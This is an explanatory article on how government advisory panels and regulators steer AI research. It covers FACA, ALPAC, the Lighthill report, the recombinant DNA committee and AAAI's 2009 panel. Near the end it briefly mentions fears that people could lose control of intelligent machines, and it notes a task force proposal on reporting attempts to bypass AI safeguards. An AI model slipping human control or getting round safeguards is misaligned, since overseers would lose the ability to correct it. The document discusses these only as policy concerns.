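# Government regulators and advisory panels on the long-term future of AI: what they decide about AI research

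## What panels and regulators are, and how governments steer AI research

Governments regularly ask groups of experts how artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to develop over the coming decades and what governments should do about AI research. These groups may be called panels, councils, commissions, boards or task forces, and scientific societies have also convened some. The practice dates back to the 1960s, when expert reviews preceded cuts in public funding for parts of the field, and it continues with the United Nations panel and the White House task force of 2026. Most such groups have no legal power. They advise a president, minister, legislature or funding agency, which then decides whether to act. A few public bodies, called regulators, can give AI developers binding orders and punish those who disobey.

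What happens when somebody ignores a body's conclusions is a better guide to its power than its name. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take companies to court, for instance, while many other commissions write one report and dissolve.

### What happens when somebody ignores the body

An advisory panel gives recommendations to whoever asked for them. The recipient can ignore them without legal consequence, though the panel's members may complain in public. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is one such panel. A commission, as the term is used here, is a temporary advisory panel that a law or an executive order (a president's written instruction to the federal government) creates to study one subject and report on it. Its recommendations aren't legally binding either. Commissions also tend to disband once they have reported, so the people who know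 the recommendations best no longer hold an official post from which to push for them.

Task forces are harder to classify because they usually consist of serving officials who coordinate their agencies and keep the powers of their own offices. In October 2026 President Trump picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering among the vice chairs. The group must report to Trump within 120 days, but he doesn't have to act on the report. Even if he doesn't, the FTC could open an investigation under the laws it already enforces, and the undersecretary could change what his office funds.

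Testing institutes evaluate AI models, usually by agreement with the companies that built them. If staff at one such institute, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, find that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, they can warn ministers and the company, but they cannot stop the release. A company that dislikes the finding can decline to hand over its next model.

Ignoring a regulator's conclusion can lead to a fine, a court order, or the loss of permission to sell. The EU AI Office is a regulator that supervises general-purpose AI models under European law.

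This test measures legal force but not influence. A panel chair whom the president trusts may well change more than a regulator with a small staff and a narrow statute. But the test does show who has to be persuaded, and for nearly every panel that is someone who isn't on it.

### The levers of research policy

Whoever receives the advice needs some means of changing what researchers do. In the United States, different people control the main ones.

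| Lever | How it affects research | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Money draws people into some fields and out of others | Congress appropriates; the president proposes and can veto; agencies divide what Congress leaves open |
| Grant conditions | Researchers who take the money accept its terms, such as sharing data or following security rules | The funding agency, within limits that Congress sets |
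| Public computing power | Universities get access to machines they could not afford | Mainly the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with money from Congress |
| Procurement | The government can demand tests or features as a term of sale | Each purchasing agency, including the Pentagon; the White House budget office issues common guidance |
| Export controls | Companies need licences to send certain chips and technology abroad | The Commerce Department, under a statute |
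| Legal duties on developers | Companies must report, test or refrain from something | Congress and state legislatures create the duties; regulators and courts enforce them |

Budgets, grants and publicly funded computers have the most influence on universities and government laboratories. The companies that build the most capable models pay for most of their own research, so a government that wants to change what these companies do has to rely more on procurement, export controls and legal duties.

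Nearly every tool in the table also depends on Congress, including those that executive branch officials use day to day. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter of the Super Intelligence Force proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force can recommend such a requirement, but imposing it on private companies would take a new statute or an existing one broad enough to cover the case.

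### From a recommendation to a grant

Suppose that in March 2027 a US panel recommends that the government "fund research on verifying AI behaviour", meaning methods for checking whether an AI system does what its developer claims. The dates below follow the normal federal budget calendar, whose deadlines Congress often misses.

Panel members who think the idea is unimportant can outvote its supporters, or reduce the sentence to a request for "further consideration".

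Someone in government must then choose to act on the recommendation. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service guide for legislators, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) write that a committee cannot require any federal action in response to its reports. If the panel advises the president, he or his delegate must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do, or why he will do nothing. A panel that advises only an agency has no general right to an answer, so the agency can let a recommendation lapse by not responding.

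Suppose an official at NSF, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, likes the idea. She has to persuade her superiors to include it in the request that NSF sends to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, in September 2027. That request covers the fiscal year that starts in October 2028. The new item competes with every existing programme, and the budget office can remove it. If it stays in, it becomes part of the budget request that the president sends to Congress in February 2028.

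Next, appropriations committees in the House and Senate can fund the item, shrink it, or give NSF a lump sum that doesn't mention verification. Congress can also pass a law that *authorises* a large sum for a verification programme, which permits the spending, but never *appropriate* the money. If there is no spending law by 1 October 2028, Congress usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending and generally blocks new programmes. The item may then wait for months or drop out of the final bill.

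Once NSF has the money, it writes a grant call. If the call invites work on "trustworthy AI" in general, reviewers may choose mostly projects on other subjects, and the recommendation will fail even though nobody rejected it. Too few good researchers may also apply. Review takes around six months, so the first grants would probably start in the second half of 2029, more than two years after the panel reported. A new president will have taken office that January and may have other plans for the money.

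A panel's recommendation can skip some of the usual steps if one well-placed person agrees with it. An agency head with uncommitted funds can issue a call for proposals within months, and a member of Congress can copy the panel's text straight into a bill.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs most US panels that have outside members. Congress passed it in 1972, amid concern that advisory committees had multiplied and were working in inconsistent and opaque ways. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives only 3%.

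Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), a board, commission, council, panel or task force counts as an advisory committee, whatever its name, if the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" it to obtain advice. The government's implementing rule defines "utilizing" a group as exercising actual management or control over it.

Congress exempted several kinds of committee from FACA. The most important exemption for AI policy covers committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. A task force of cabinet members can therefore meet in private without a FACA charter, but adding one outside member normally changes that. The Super Intelligence Force is a borderline case. The Hindustan Times listed David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as "external participants", and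 whether FACA applies may depend on whether they are members or only people the members consult. FACA also exempts committees created by the National Academy of Sciences and those of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. The director of national intelligence can exempt the office's committees on national security grounds.

Unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise, a committee that FACA does cover only advises, and the president or a federal officer alone decides what to do about the matters on which it reports. The committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter that states its task, whom it reports to, its expected costs, how long it needs, and any powers it has beyond advice. It lapses after two years unless the president or the agency renews it, or Congress has set a different term.

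An advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. Congress gave no formula for this balance. An agency that sets up a committee on its own authority must submit a plan for drawing members from people affected by or interested in the subject. For committees that Congress or the president requires, the balance depends on the text that created the committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, agency heads have the final say over who sits, unless a statute or presidential directive gives the choice to someone else. The official who wants the advice therefore often picks the advisers, and Congress called for safeguards against improper influence by the appointing official or by special interests.

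Conflict-of-interest rules depend on the capacity in which a panel member serves. Some outside experts join as "special government employees", who must disclose their finances to the agency and, where necessary, agree on a remedy for any conflict. Others join as "representatives" of an industry, a union or another recognisable group. Agencies expect representatives to speak for their side and, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, do not review them for conflicts. An AI executive could therefore sit on a panel about AI spending with or without disclosing their finances, depending on how the agency classified the seat.

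FACA's best-known rules concern openness. Committees must normally announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, let the public attend and submit statements, keep detailed minutes, and let the public inspect their working papers, subject to the exceptions in freedom-of-information law. Officials can close a session, for example to protect trade secrets, if they give their reasons in writing. A federal officer must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it. Except on presidential committees, that officer also approves the agenda, so an agency that doesn't want to hear about verification research could exclude the subject.

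Committee members may still meet privately to do research or draft papers for a later meeting. The implementing rule also exempts subcommittees that report to a parent committee instead of directly to an official, although the statute's definition of a committee includes them. Government auditors found in 2020 that some committees were not following the rules on minutes.

Most enforcement of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) comes from outsiders who sue. In January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law with its Climate Working Group, five scientists handpicked by the energy secretary. The group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The department argued that the scientists had merely exchanged facts and information with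 an official, which FACA does not cover. Young disagreed because they had given policy advice. By the time he ruled, the group had disbanded and officials had used its report to support repealing a central finding of US climate policy. A successful FACA lawsuit may come too late to affect the decision that the advice informed.

A lawsuit filed in November 2026 seeks to stop Project Meridian before it finishes its work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up the group on 30 September to study future battlefields and propose weapons and technologies for them. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the project has no charter, meets behind closed doors and lacks balance. The announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, both leaders of large defence contractors, and the complaint describes no member who would speak to the public risks of relying on AI in military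 action. The plaintiffs, three watchdog organisations, want the court to halt the work before the final recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, and to bar the Pentagon from acting on them for as long as the project violates the law. The Pentagon appears to dispute that the project is an advisory committee. Scott Amey, a critic quoted in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), complained that officials were presenting it as something like a contractor's service.

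### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

A panel that cannot compel anyone depends on people accepting its advice. To describe why people might accept it, political scientists use terms from debates about whether the European Union is democratic. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which rests on political participation by the people, from *output* legitimacy, which rests on governing effectively for them. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added *throughput* legitimacy, which rests on whether the process in between works well and whether those in charge are accountable, transparent and open to consultation.

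A panel on the use of AI in hospitals can gain three kinds of legitimacy. If patients' groups and nurses' unions choose some of its members, people may accept its advice because somebody spoke for them, which is input legitimacy. The panel gains throughput legitimacy if it publishes its minutes and its members' shareholdings, so that outsiders can see how it reached its conclusions. It gains output legitimacy if a test it recommended catches a faulty diagnostic system before hospitals buy it.

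The fit with advisory panels is a little loose, because Scharpf tied input mainly to elections, and voters do not elect expert panels. On his strict definition, a panel can get input legitimacy only from the elected politician who appointed it. Applying the term to panels themselves means broadening it to cover who has a seat and whom the members hear. In that broader sense, FACA's balance rule is mostly about input, while its rules on charters, minutes and open meetings concern throughput. The act does not guarantee that the advice will be good.

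Schmidt also argues that throughput works differently from input and output. Good results can sometimes make up for thin participation, and wide participation for mediocre results. In her view, a clean process can't make up for either, but a biased, corrupt or incompetent one damages trust even when participation is wide and results are good. Schmidt (2019) kept to this position in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, where she argued that throughput is no substitute for input or output but that legitimacy requires it.

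The Climate Working Group looks like an example of this, though an ambiguous one. Young's ruling was about secrecy, not climate science. But more than 85 scientists had also attacked the substance of the group's report in a 459-page document that the Los Angeles Times described as withering, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from how the group worked and how much from what it wrote.

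## Three early panels that cut or controlled research

In 1964, eight years before Congress passed FACA, three US agencies asked a panel whether computers would ever translate Russian well enough to justify what the agencies were spending on the problem. In 1971, Britain's main funder of university science asked one mathematician to assess AI as a whole. AI researchers have long blamed the two resulting reports for periods of scarce funding. They have some reason to, though the record is more complicated than the usual story. A third panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, had nothing to do with AI but had more control over research than either of the others, because biologists could not begin certain experiments until it had reviewed their plans.

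### ALPAC and machine translation

By October 1963, the Defense Department, the CIA and NSF had funded machine translation research for about a decade. That month, NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise all three agencies. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 and cost the agencies $59,000. Its chairman submitted its findings in August 1965, but the National Academy of Sciences didn't publish them, as *Language and Machines*, until November 1966.

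John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. He served with the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the AI researcher Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. A seventh member, the linguist Charles Hockett, resigned before the writing began. In *ALPAC*, a historian's review of the report thirty years later, Hutchins (1996) describes Hays and Oettinger as disillusioned with the field by the time they joined. Nobody on the committee was still building a translation system, though several people who were doing so gave evidence. Harvard, which employed both Carroll and Oettinger, had received about $1.26 million for work in the area, including a grant dated two months after the committee's first meeting. That might be questioned as a conflict of interest today, although the committee went on to recommend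 less money for machine translation.

The members' choice of what to measure largely determined the outcome. They reasoned that an agency could support machine translation research either as good science relevant to its mission or as a way to get translations sooner, cheaper or better. They concluded that agencies had spent most of the money for the second reason, so they judged machine translation as a product, comparing it with the human translators an agency could hire instead.

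Human translators were plentiful. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office that sent work to specialists working at home, had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for full-time translators. The government was spending roughly $13 million a year on translation, and the committee was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums to mechanise such a small and poorly paid trade.

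The committee imagined an agency whose 50 analysts needed 11 million words of Russian text a year, and compared the costs of different ways to supply it.

| Method | Quality, as the committee rated it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | Just over $80,000 |
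| Machine output, corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

The committee offered these figures "with diffidence", and some are weak. It had no cost data for the glossary systems, which were running in Germany and Luxembourg, so it estimated their costs from claims about how much translator time they saved. The figure for corrected machine output was probably too low, because it left out overheads.

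Uncorrected output was so cheap that the committee needed a reason to reject it, and found one in the reader's time. Its formula for the money saved on each 1,000 Russian words was

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is what an hour of the reader's time costs, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours one reader needs for the machine and the human version. The committee put in $21.60, $7.63 and $10 for the first three, and 0.16 and 0.08 hours for the reading times. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents for every reader. Machine output wins with up to 17 readers and loses with 18 or more, and one agency routinely printed 175 copies of most translations.

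That result depends on the assumption that raw machine output takes twice as long to read, a figure from an experiment that Carroll ran for the committee. A separate study by the American Institutes for Research, which the National Academy of Sciences also reported, found that readers were only 21% slower. With that number, the formula's break-even point moves past 60 readers. Machine translation still costs more at 175 copies, if each copy has a reader, but it would have been cheaper for many smaller jobs. However, the same study found that comprehension of physics texts was 29% lower with raw machine output, a loss the formula leaves out.

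Machine translation was also slow, at least as the Air Force used it. A document took 109 days on average to pass through the translation system at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. An outside contractor needed about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words, and the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The computer caused little of the Air Force's delay, most of which built up while documents waited for human editors and for staff to put the pages and figures together.

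Carroll's experiment on translation quality was the most careful part of the work. He used six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines, and drew 144 sentences from the book. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated each sentence for intelligibility without being told where it came from. The scale ran from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear), with 5 meaning that the general idea emerges "only after considerable study". The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. The students also rated how much they learned from an accurate version after reading each translation, a measure of lost meaning, and the ranking was the same. Eighteen readers of Russian also rated the sentences, and their ratings agreed with this ranking.

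Other comparisons were weaker. Seven editors ranked ten translations, and the committee reported that the Joint Publications Research Service's were better than the Air Force's, but conceded in its statistical appendix that the sample was too small to rule out chance. The committee also printed recent machine output beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and remarked that the older sentences read better. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program handled only a restricted set of sentences chosen for it, while the newer systems, two of them still prototypes, had to translate ordinary, unprepared scientific prose.

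The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its formal recommendations were milder, and it did not recommend ending the research outright. It asked the agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without requiring it to promise better translation. It also asked for work on practical improvements such as glossaries, faster human translation and better ways of measuring quality.

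Members of a senior Academy committee feared that the agencies would read the report as a reason to stop everything. They asked Pierce for a supplementary statement, and in July 1966 their chairman, Harvey Brooks, forwarded it with a covering letter that is now at the front of the report. Pierce estimated that it would be justified to spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on four or five centres for computational linguistics, at $600,000 to $700,000 each. Several members of his committee worked in or near that field.

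### Did ALPAC end the funding?

Hutchins opens his 1996 article by saying that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years. Near the end he writes that its impact "can be exaggerated", and much of his evidence supports this. Machine translation projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962. Georgetown, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no money after 1963. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. In another history, in *Machine Translation*, Hutchins writes that most research funding was lost for one decade, not two.

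The committee's own spending table also shows that funding fell before anyone had read the committee's conclusions. Air Force support dropped from $2,045,000 in the 1964 fiscal year to $680,000 in 1965. But NSF was still making sizeable grants in May and June 1965, to the University of Chicago and Wayne State. The table's total is doubtful. The committee wrote that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects, but Hutchins finds that this figure includes conferences, a British laboratory and probably a lot of computer equipment. He thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer to the truth for American machine translation research.

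The report probably made it hard to start new projects. Nelson (1967), reporting on it for *Science*, noted that only a few US institutions still had projects and that "the bloom is now off the rose". According to Hutchins, researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in the subject for years afterwards. An official who wanted to fund a new project would have had to explain why the Academy was wrong. Brooks's letter seems to have done little to prevent this, since readers remembered the verdict on translation much better than the case for linguistics.

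### Lighthill's review of British AI

Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and aircraft noise, wrote the British review alone. Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, asked him for it in a letter on 20 September 1971. *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, a catalogue of his papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives, quotes the request for "a considered appreciation of the subject of artificial intelligence", including its practitioners and its needs. Lighthill delivered his survey in 1972, and the Council published it in 1973.

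The Council funded most university science in Britain and had to decide on AI grant applications. In his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented himself as a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He hoped the survey would help other lay people, such as Council members, prepare for more specialist advice. He billed the Council £491.40 for 39 days' work and listed about 50 people he had consulted, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of the field.

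Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, or machines that replace people in particular industrial or military tasks. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge", was supposed to connect the other two, and he identified it largely with building robots. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that he saw tangible gains from factory automation and from computers in psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of AI pursued for its own sake. If A and C could each stand on their own and B had achieved little, there was little reason to treat AI as a separate subject.

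His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has to pick one of ten options at each step of a plan, there are a million possible six-step plans and a trillion possible twelve-step plans. More generally, *b* options at each of *d* steps give *b* to the power *d* possibilities. With ten options per step, a computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead. In chess, where a typical position has about 35 legal moves, it would gain not quite two moves. Lighthill thought that in mathematical theorem proving the explosion was already "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

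A program can cut the twelve-step plan from a trillion possibilities to about half a million by discarding seven of the ten options at each step. Lighthill knew this, but he argued that the rules for discarding options came from people who understood the particular problem, so a good chess program embodied knowledge of chess and showed little about intelligence in general. Many AI researchers thought that finding general ways to acquire and use such knowledge was their whole subject. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the company DeepMind built in 2017, learned which moves to ignore in three different games by playing against itself. That favours the researchers' view, although AlphaZero used far more computing power than anybody had in 1973.

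In a postscript, Lighthill highly praised one piece of work in category B, a program called SHRDLU that followed typed English instructions about a simulated table of blocks. Terry Winograd had written it as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lighthill cautioned against generalizing from one success and predicted that the best further developments would come from category C. It is hard to see what single result could have changed his mind about category B, since he could assign further work on any success to category A or C.

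The Council printed the survey with replies as a "paper symposium", available online as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the middle category as basic research with its own questions. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, accepted that the field's main scientific value was what it could teach about human thought. But he objected that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

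Donald Michie had the most to lose, because he ran a large AI and robotics group at Edinburgh. He was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and reluctant to consult AI experts, especially abroad. The last charge is hard to reconcile with the list of people Lighthill consulted, which included Minsky and McCarthy, though the list doesn't show how long he spent with them. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy pointed out that Lighthill had named many authors without citing any specific papers. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar found that Michie had drawn the field for the Council in the 1960s as a dumbbell, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bridge between them. Lighthill's map of the field is so similar that Agar thinks he must have taken it, directly or indirectly,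 from Michie.

### Did Lighthill cause the cuts?

A common account, repeated in AI textbooks, is that Britain ended support for AI at all but a couple of universities because of Lighthill's report. The most visible change was at Edinburgh, where Michie's robotics programme lost its backing. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI work and moved him into a small unit of his own. Eleven researchers from California and Massachusetts wrote to Flowers about the report in May 1973, with no evident effect.

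Agar's archival research shows that the Council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" on an apparently independent report. The Royal Society calls the steer quite strong and connects it with the Council's worries about cost. If Flowers and his colleagues already doubted that AI at Edinburgh was worth the money, the report may have given them a respectable reason to do what they were inclined to do anyway. But the steer doesn't prove that they had decided, and Agar also finds that the conclusions fit Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill might well have written much the same report without prompting.

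The follow-up was not independent either. Flowers chaired the group that advised on what to do next. Its members included Lighthill and two of the people who had commented on his survey in print, Needham and Sutherland, but not Michie.

Lighthill never accepted that he had damaged the field. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". A month earlier, Needham and another Cambridge colleague had told the Council that Edinburgh needed a significant upgrade in staff and facilities, which casts doubt on his claim. Some of the hostility to Michie's group was local and predated the report. According to the sociologist James Fleck, other departments with heavy teaching loads resented the group's publicity and its freedom to concentrate on research. Lighthill's report seems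 to have been one of several causes of the damage, and its effect on Edinburgh is easier to establish than its effect on British AI as a whole.

### From the moratorium to Asilomar

Biologists in the early 1970s learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried about what would happen if human gut bacteria picked up genes from a cancer-causing virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists, several of whom had invented the techniques involved, published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a National Academy of Sciences committee. They asked colleagues everywhere to hold off voluntarily from two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

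The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee that would study the hazards and write guidelines. The government chartered this committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), in October 1974.

About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The AAAI, an AI society, later used the centre's name for a panel of its own. The organisers included Berg and Sydney Brenner, a British biologist whom Lighthill had consulted about AI three years before. They limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. By the last morning most participants had agreed that the research should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, with the most dangerous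 experiments still off limits. The RAC held its first meeting the next day.

By all accounts scientists kept to the moratorium, but it was voluntary. A biologist who ignored Berg's letter would have faced only some angry colleagues. NIH changed this in June 1976, when it issued guidelines based on the RAC's drafts.

### How the RAC came to review experiments

The guidelines sorted experiments by risk. Researchers had to work at one of four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory designed for deadly germs (P4). For riskier genes, they also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. NIH prohibited some experiments, including deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment and, in most cases, growing them in batches of more than ten litres.

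NIH had no general power to regulate biology, but it could set conditions on its grants, so it required grantees to follow its guidelines. For example, if a university biologist wanted to clone a mouse gene in bacteria in 1977, her university had to set up a committee to check her facilities, and both she and the university had to promise in writing to follow the guidelines. NIH staff checked the containment she proposed. NIH also had to certify any new strain of weakened bacteria before she could use it, and it relied on the RAC to examine the evidence. The 1978 revision of the guidelines let NIH's director approve exceptions to the prohibitions after hearing from the RAC, so a scientist who wanted to do a prohibited experiment then had to bring the plan to that committee.

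Formally, the RAC still only advised, and the director could act without its approval. In December 1992 the director, Bernadine Healy, allowed a doctor in San Diego to give a gene-based treatment to one dying patient without the committee's review. Such exceptions were rare enough to cause an uproar, and scientists normally treated the RAC's approval as the one they needed.

The penalties were financial. NIH could suspend or end the grant for an offending project and, under the later rules, other recombinant DNA grants at the same institution, which gave universities a strong reason to police their own staff. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals. NIH withdrew some of his funding and put his remaining work under special supervision. It didn't fine him, and it had no power to stop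 him practising medicine.

The guidelines could seriously burden even researchers who obeyed them. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required the highest level of containment under the rules. The group flew to a military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down in England to do the work.

### Why private firms fell largely outside

A company that took no NIH money had not promised to follow the guidelines and had no grant to lose. Genentech, a young private biotechnology firm in California, was racing Gilbert's group to make insulin. It also used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines treated more leniently than DNA from human cells. Genentech did not need to work at Porton Down, and it made insulin first.

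Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everybody, but none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against some of them, and urgency faded as the early experiments produced no disasters. A few local governments acted on their own, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed an ordinance in 1977 that covered companies as well as its universities.

NIH invited firms to comply voluntarily, and many did. Eli Lilly, for example, asked for clearance to grow insulin-producing bacteria in large tanks. Firms had reason to cooperate, since the RAC's approval could help them reassure nervous neighbours and would put them in a better position if somebody sued. But the RAC was a FACA committee and normally met in public, which made firms worry about trade secrets, so NIH arranged closed sessions to discuss their plans.

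The gap mattered most when scientists wanted to test recombinant organisms outside the laboratory. In 1983 NIH, on the RAC's advice, approved a University of California field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The judge could stop the university's test because its researchers needed NIH's approval. A company planning a similar test had asked for the RAC's approval only as a courtesy, so the court had no comparable power over it. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had legal power over companies, soon took over most such cases.

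### Public members and the end of the RAC's reviews

The first RAC consisted entirely of scientists, many of them working in or close to the research it regulated. A political scientist and an ethicist joined within a couple of years, but critics in Congress and environmental groups still objected that NIH was both promoting and policing recombinant DNA research, with advice from people who wanted the work to go ahead. The objection gained strength in 1978, when NIH proposed to relax the guidelines, because scientists would appear to be loosening their own rules even if the change was justified.

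Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, approved the relaxed guidelines that December but changed who would oversee them. He enlarged the RAC to 25 members and brought in more people from fields such as law, public health and environmental protection. At least a fifth of each university's safety committee now had to come from outside the institution. NIH also had to publish major proposed changes and invite comments before adopting them. Ray Thornton, a former congressman who had led hearings on recombinant DNA, later chaired the RAC.

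Policy kept loosening after the newcomers joined. Within about a year the enlarged committee recommended freeing most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* from the stricter requirements, and NIH agreed. By then researchers had evidence that the strain was unlikely to spread disease, so the relaxation may have been right. Califano's change mostly added input and throughput legitimacy, because opponents of a decision found it harder to claim that only scientists with a stake in the research had taken part.

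As routine cloning dropped out of its work, the RAC turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients. It debated the first trials in public and in 1990 approved what is usually counted as the first authorised treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to approve these trials, under a statute that applied to both companies and universities, and researchers complained about going through two reviews. In 1996 Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, proposed abolishing the RAC. After protests he kept a smaller version, but in 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve gene therapy trials and left the committee to discuss the novel ones.

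An Institute of Medicine panel advised in 2013 that the RAC should review individual trials only in exceptional cases, and NIH adopted that approach in 2016. In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews, saying they duplicated the FDA's work. It renamed the committee and broadened its role to advising on emerging biotechnology.

### Persuading a funder and binding its grantees

ALPAC and Lighthill could affect research only by changing what a funder wanted to support, so scientists who lost funding could look for another funder. For example, the University of Texas's machine translation project stopped in 1975 and, according to Hutchins, started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

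NIH applied the RAC's advice by attaching conditions to its continuing funding, and those conditions applied again with every new experiment. Under the 1978 guidelines, if Siemens had paid for a university biologist's cloning experiment, she would still have had to follow NIH's rules as long as anyone at her university was using an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research. To avoid those rules, she would have had to leave for a company.

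## The AAAI presidential panels of 2009 and 2025

Government funders asked for both the ALPAC report and Lighthill's. AI researchers started the next two panels through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI called them "presidential panels" after its own president, a researcher elected by its members. The panels had no connection to the White House and no public authority. No agency had requested their advice, so FACA didn't apply and no official had to respond.

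### The 2008–09 panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then AAAI's president, commissioned the first panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Horvitz later sat on a US commission on AI and national security. Under the panel's terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, members were to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. They were also to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines, and to think about research guidelines and about policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems.

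Some of those fears went back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularised the word "singularity" for a similar idea.

The panel had 25 members, including both chairs, and nearly all were computer scientists. Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, for example, worked on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun had led the team behind a famous self-driving car. The members closest to other disciplines were Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, Edwina Rissland, who studied legal reasoning with computers, and Greg Cooper, who worked on medical data. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the successor project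 AI100, describes the panel as AI experts "along with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, and law". That seems to overstate the panel's breadth, since only Boden and Rissland could represent those three fields.

The panel's members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in February 2009. AAAI's group photograph from the meeting shows 19 of the 25.

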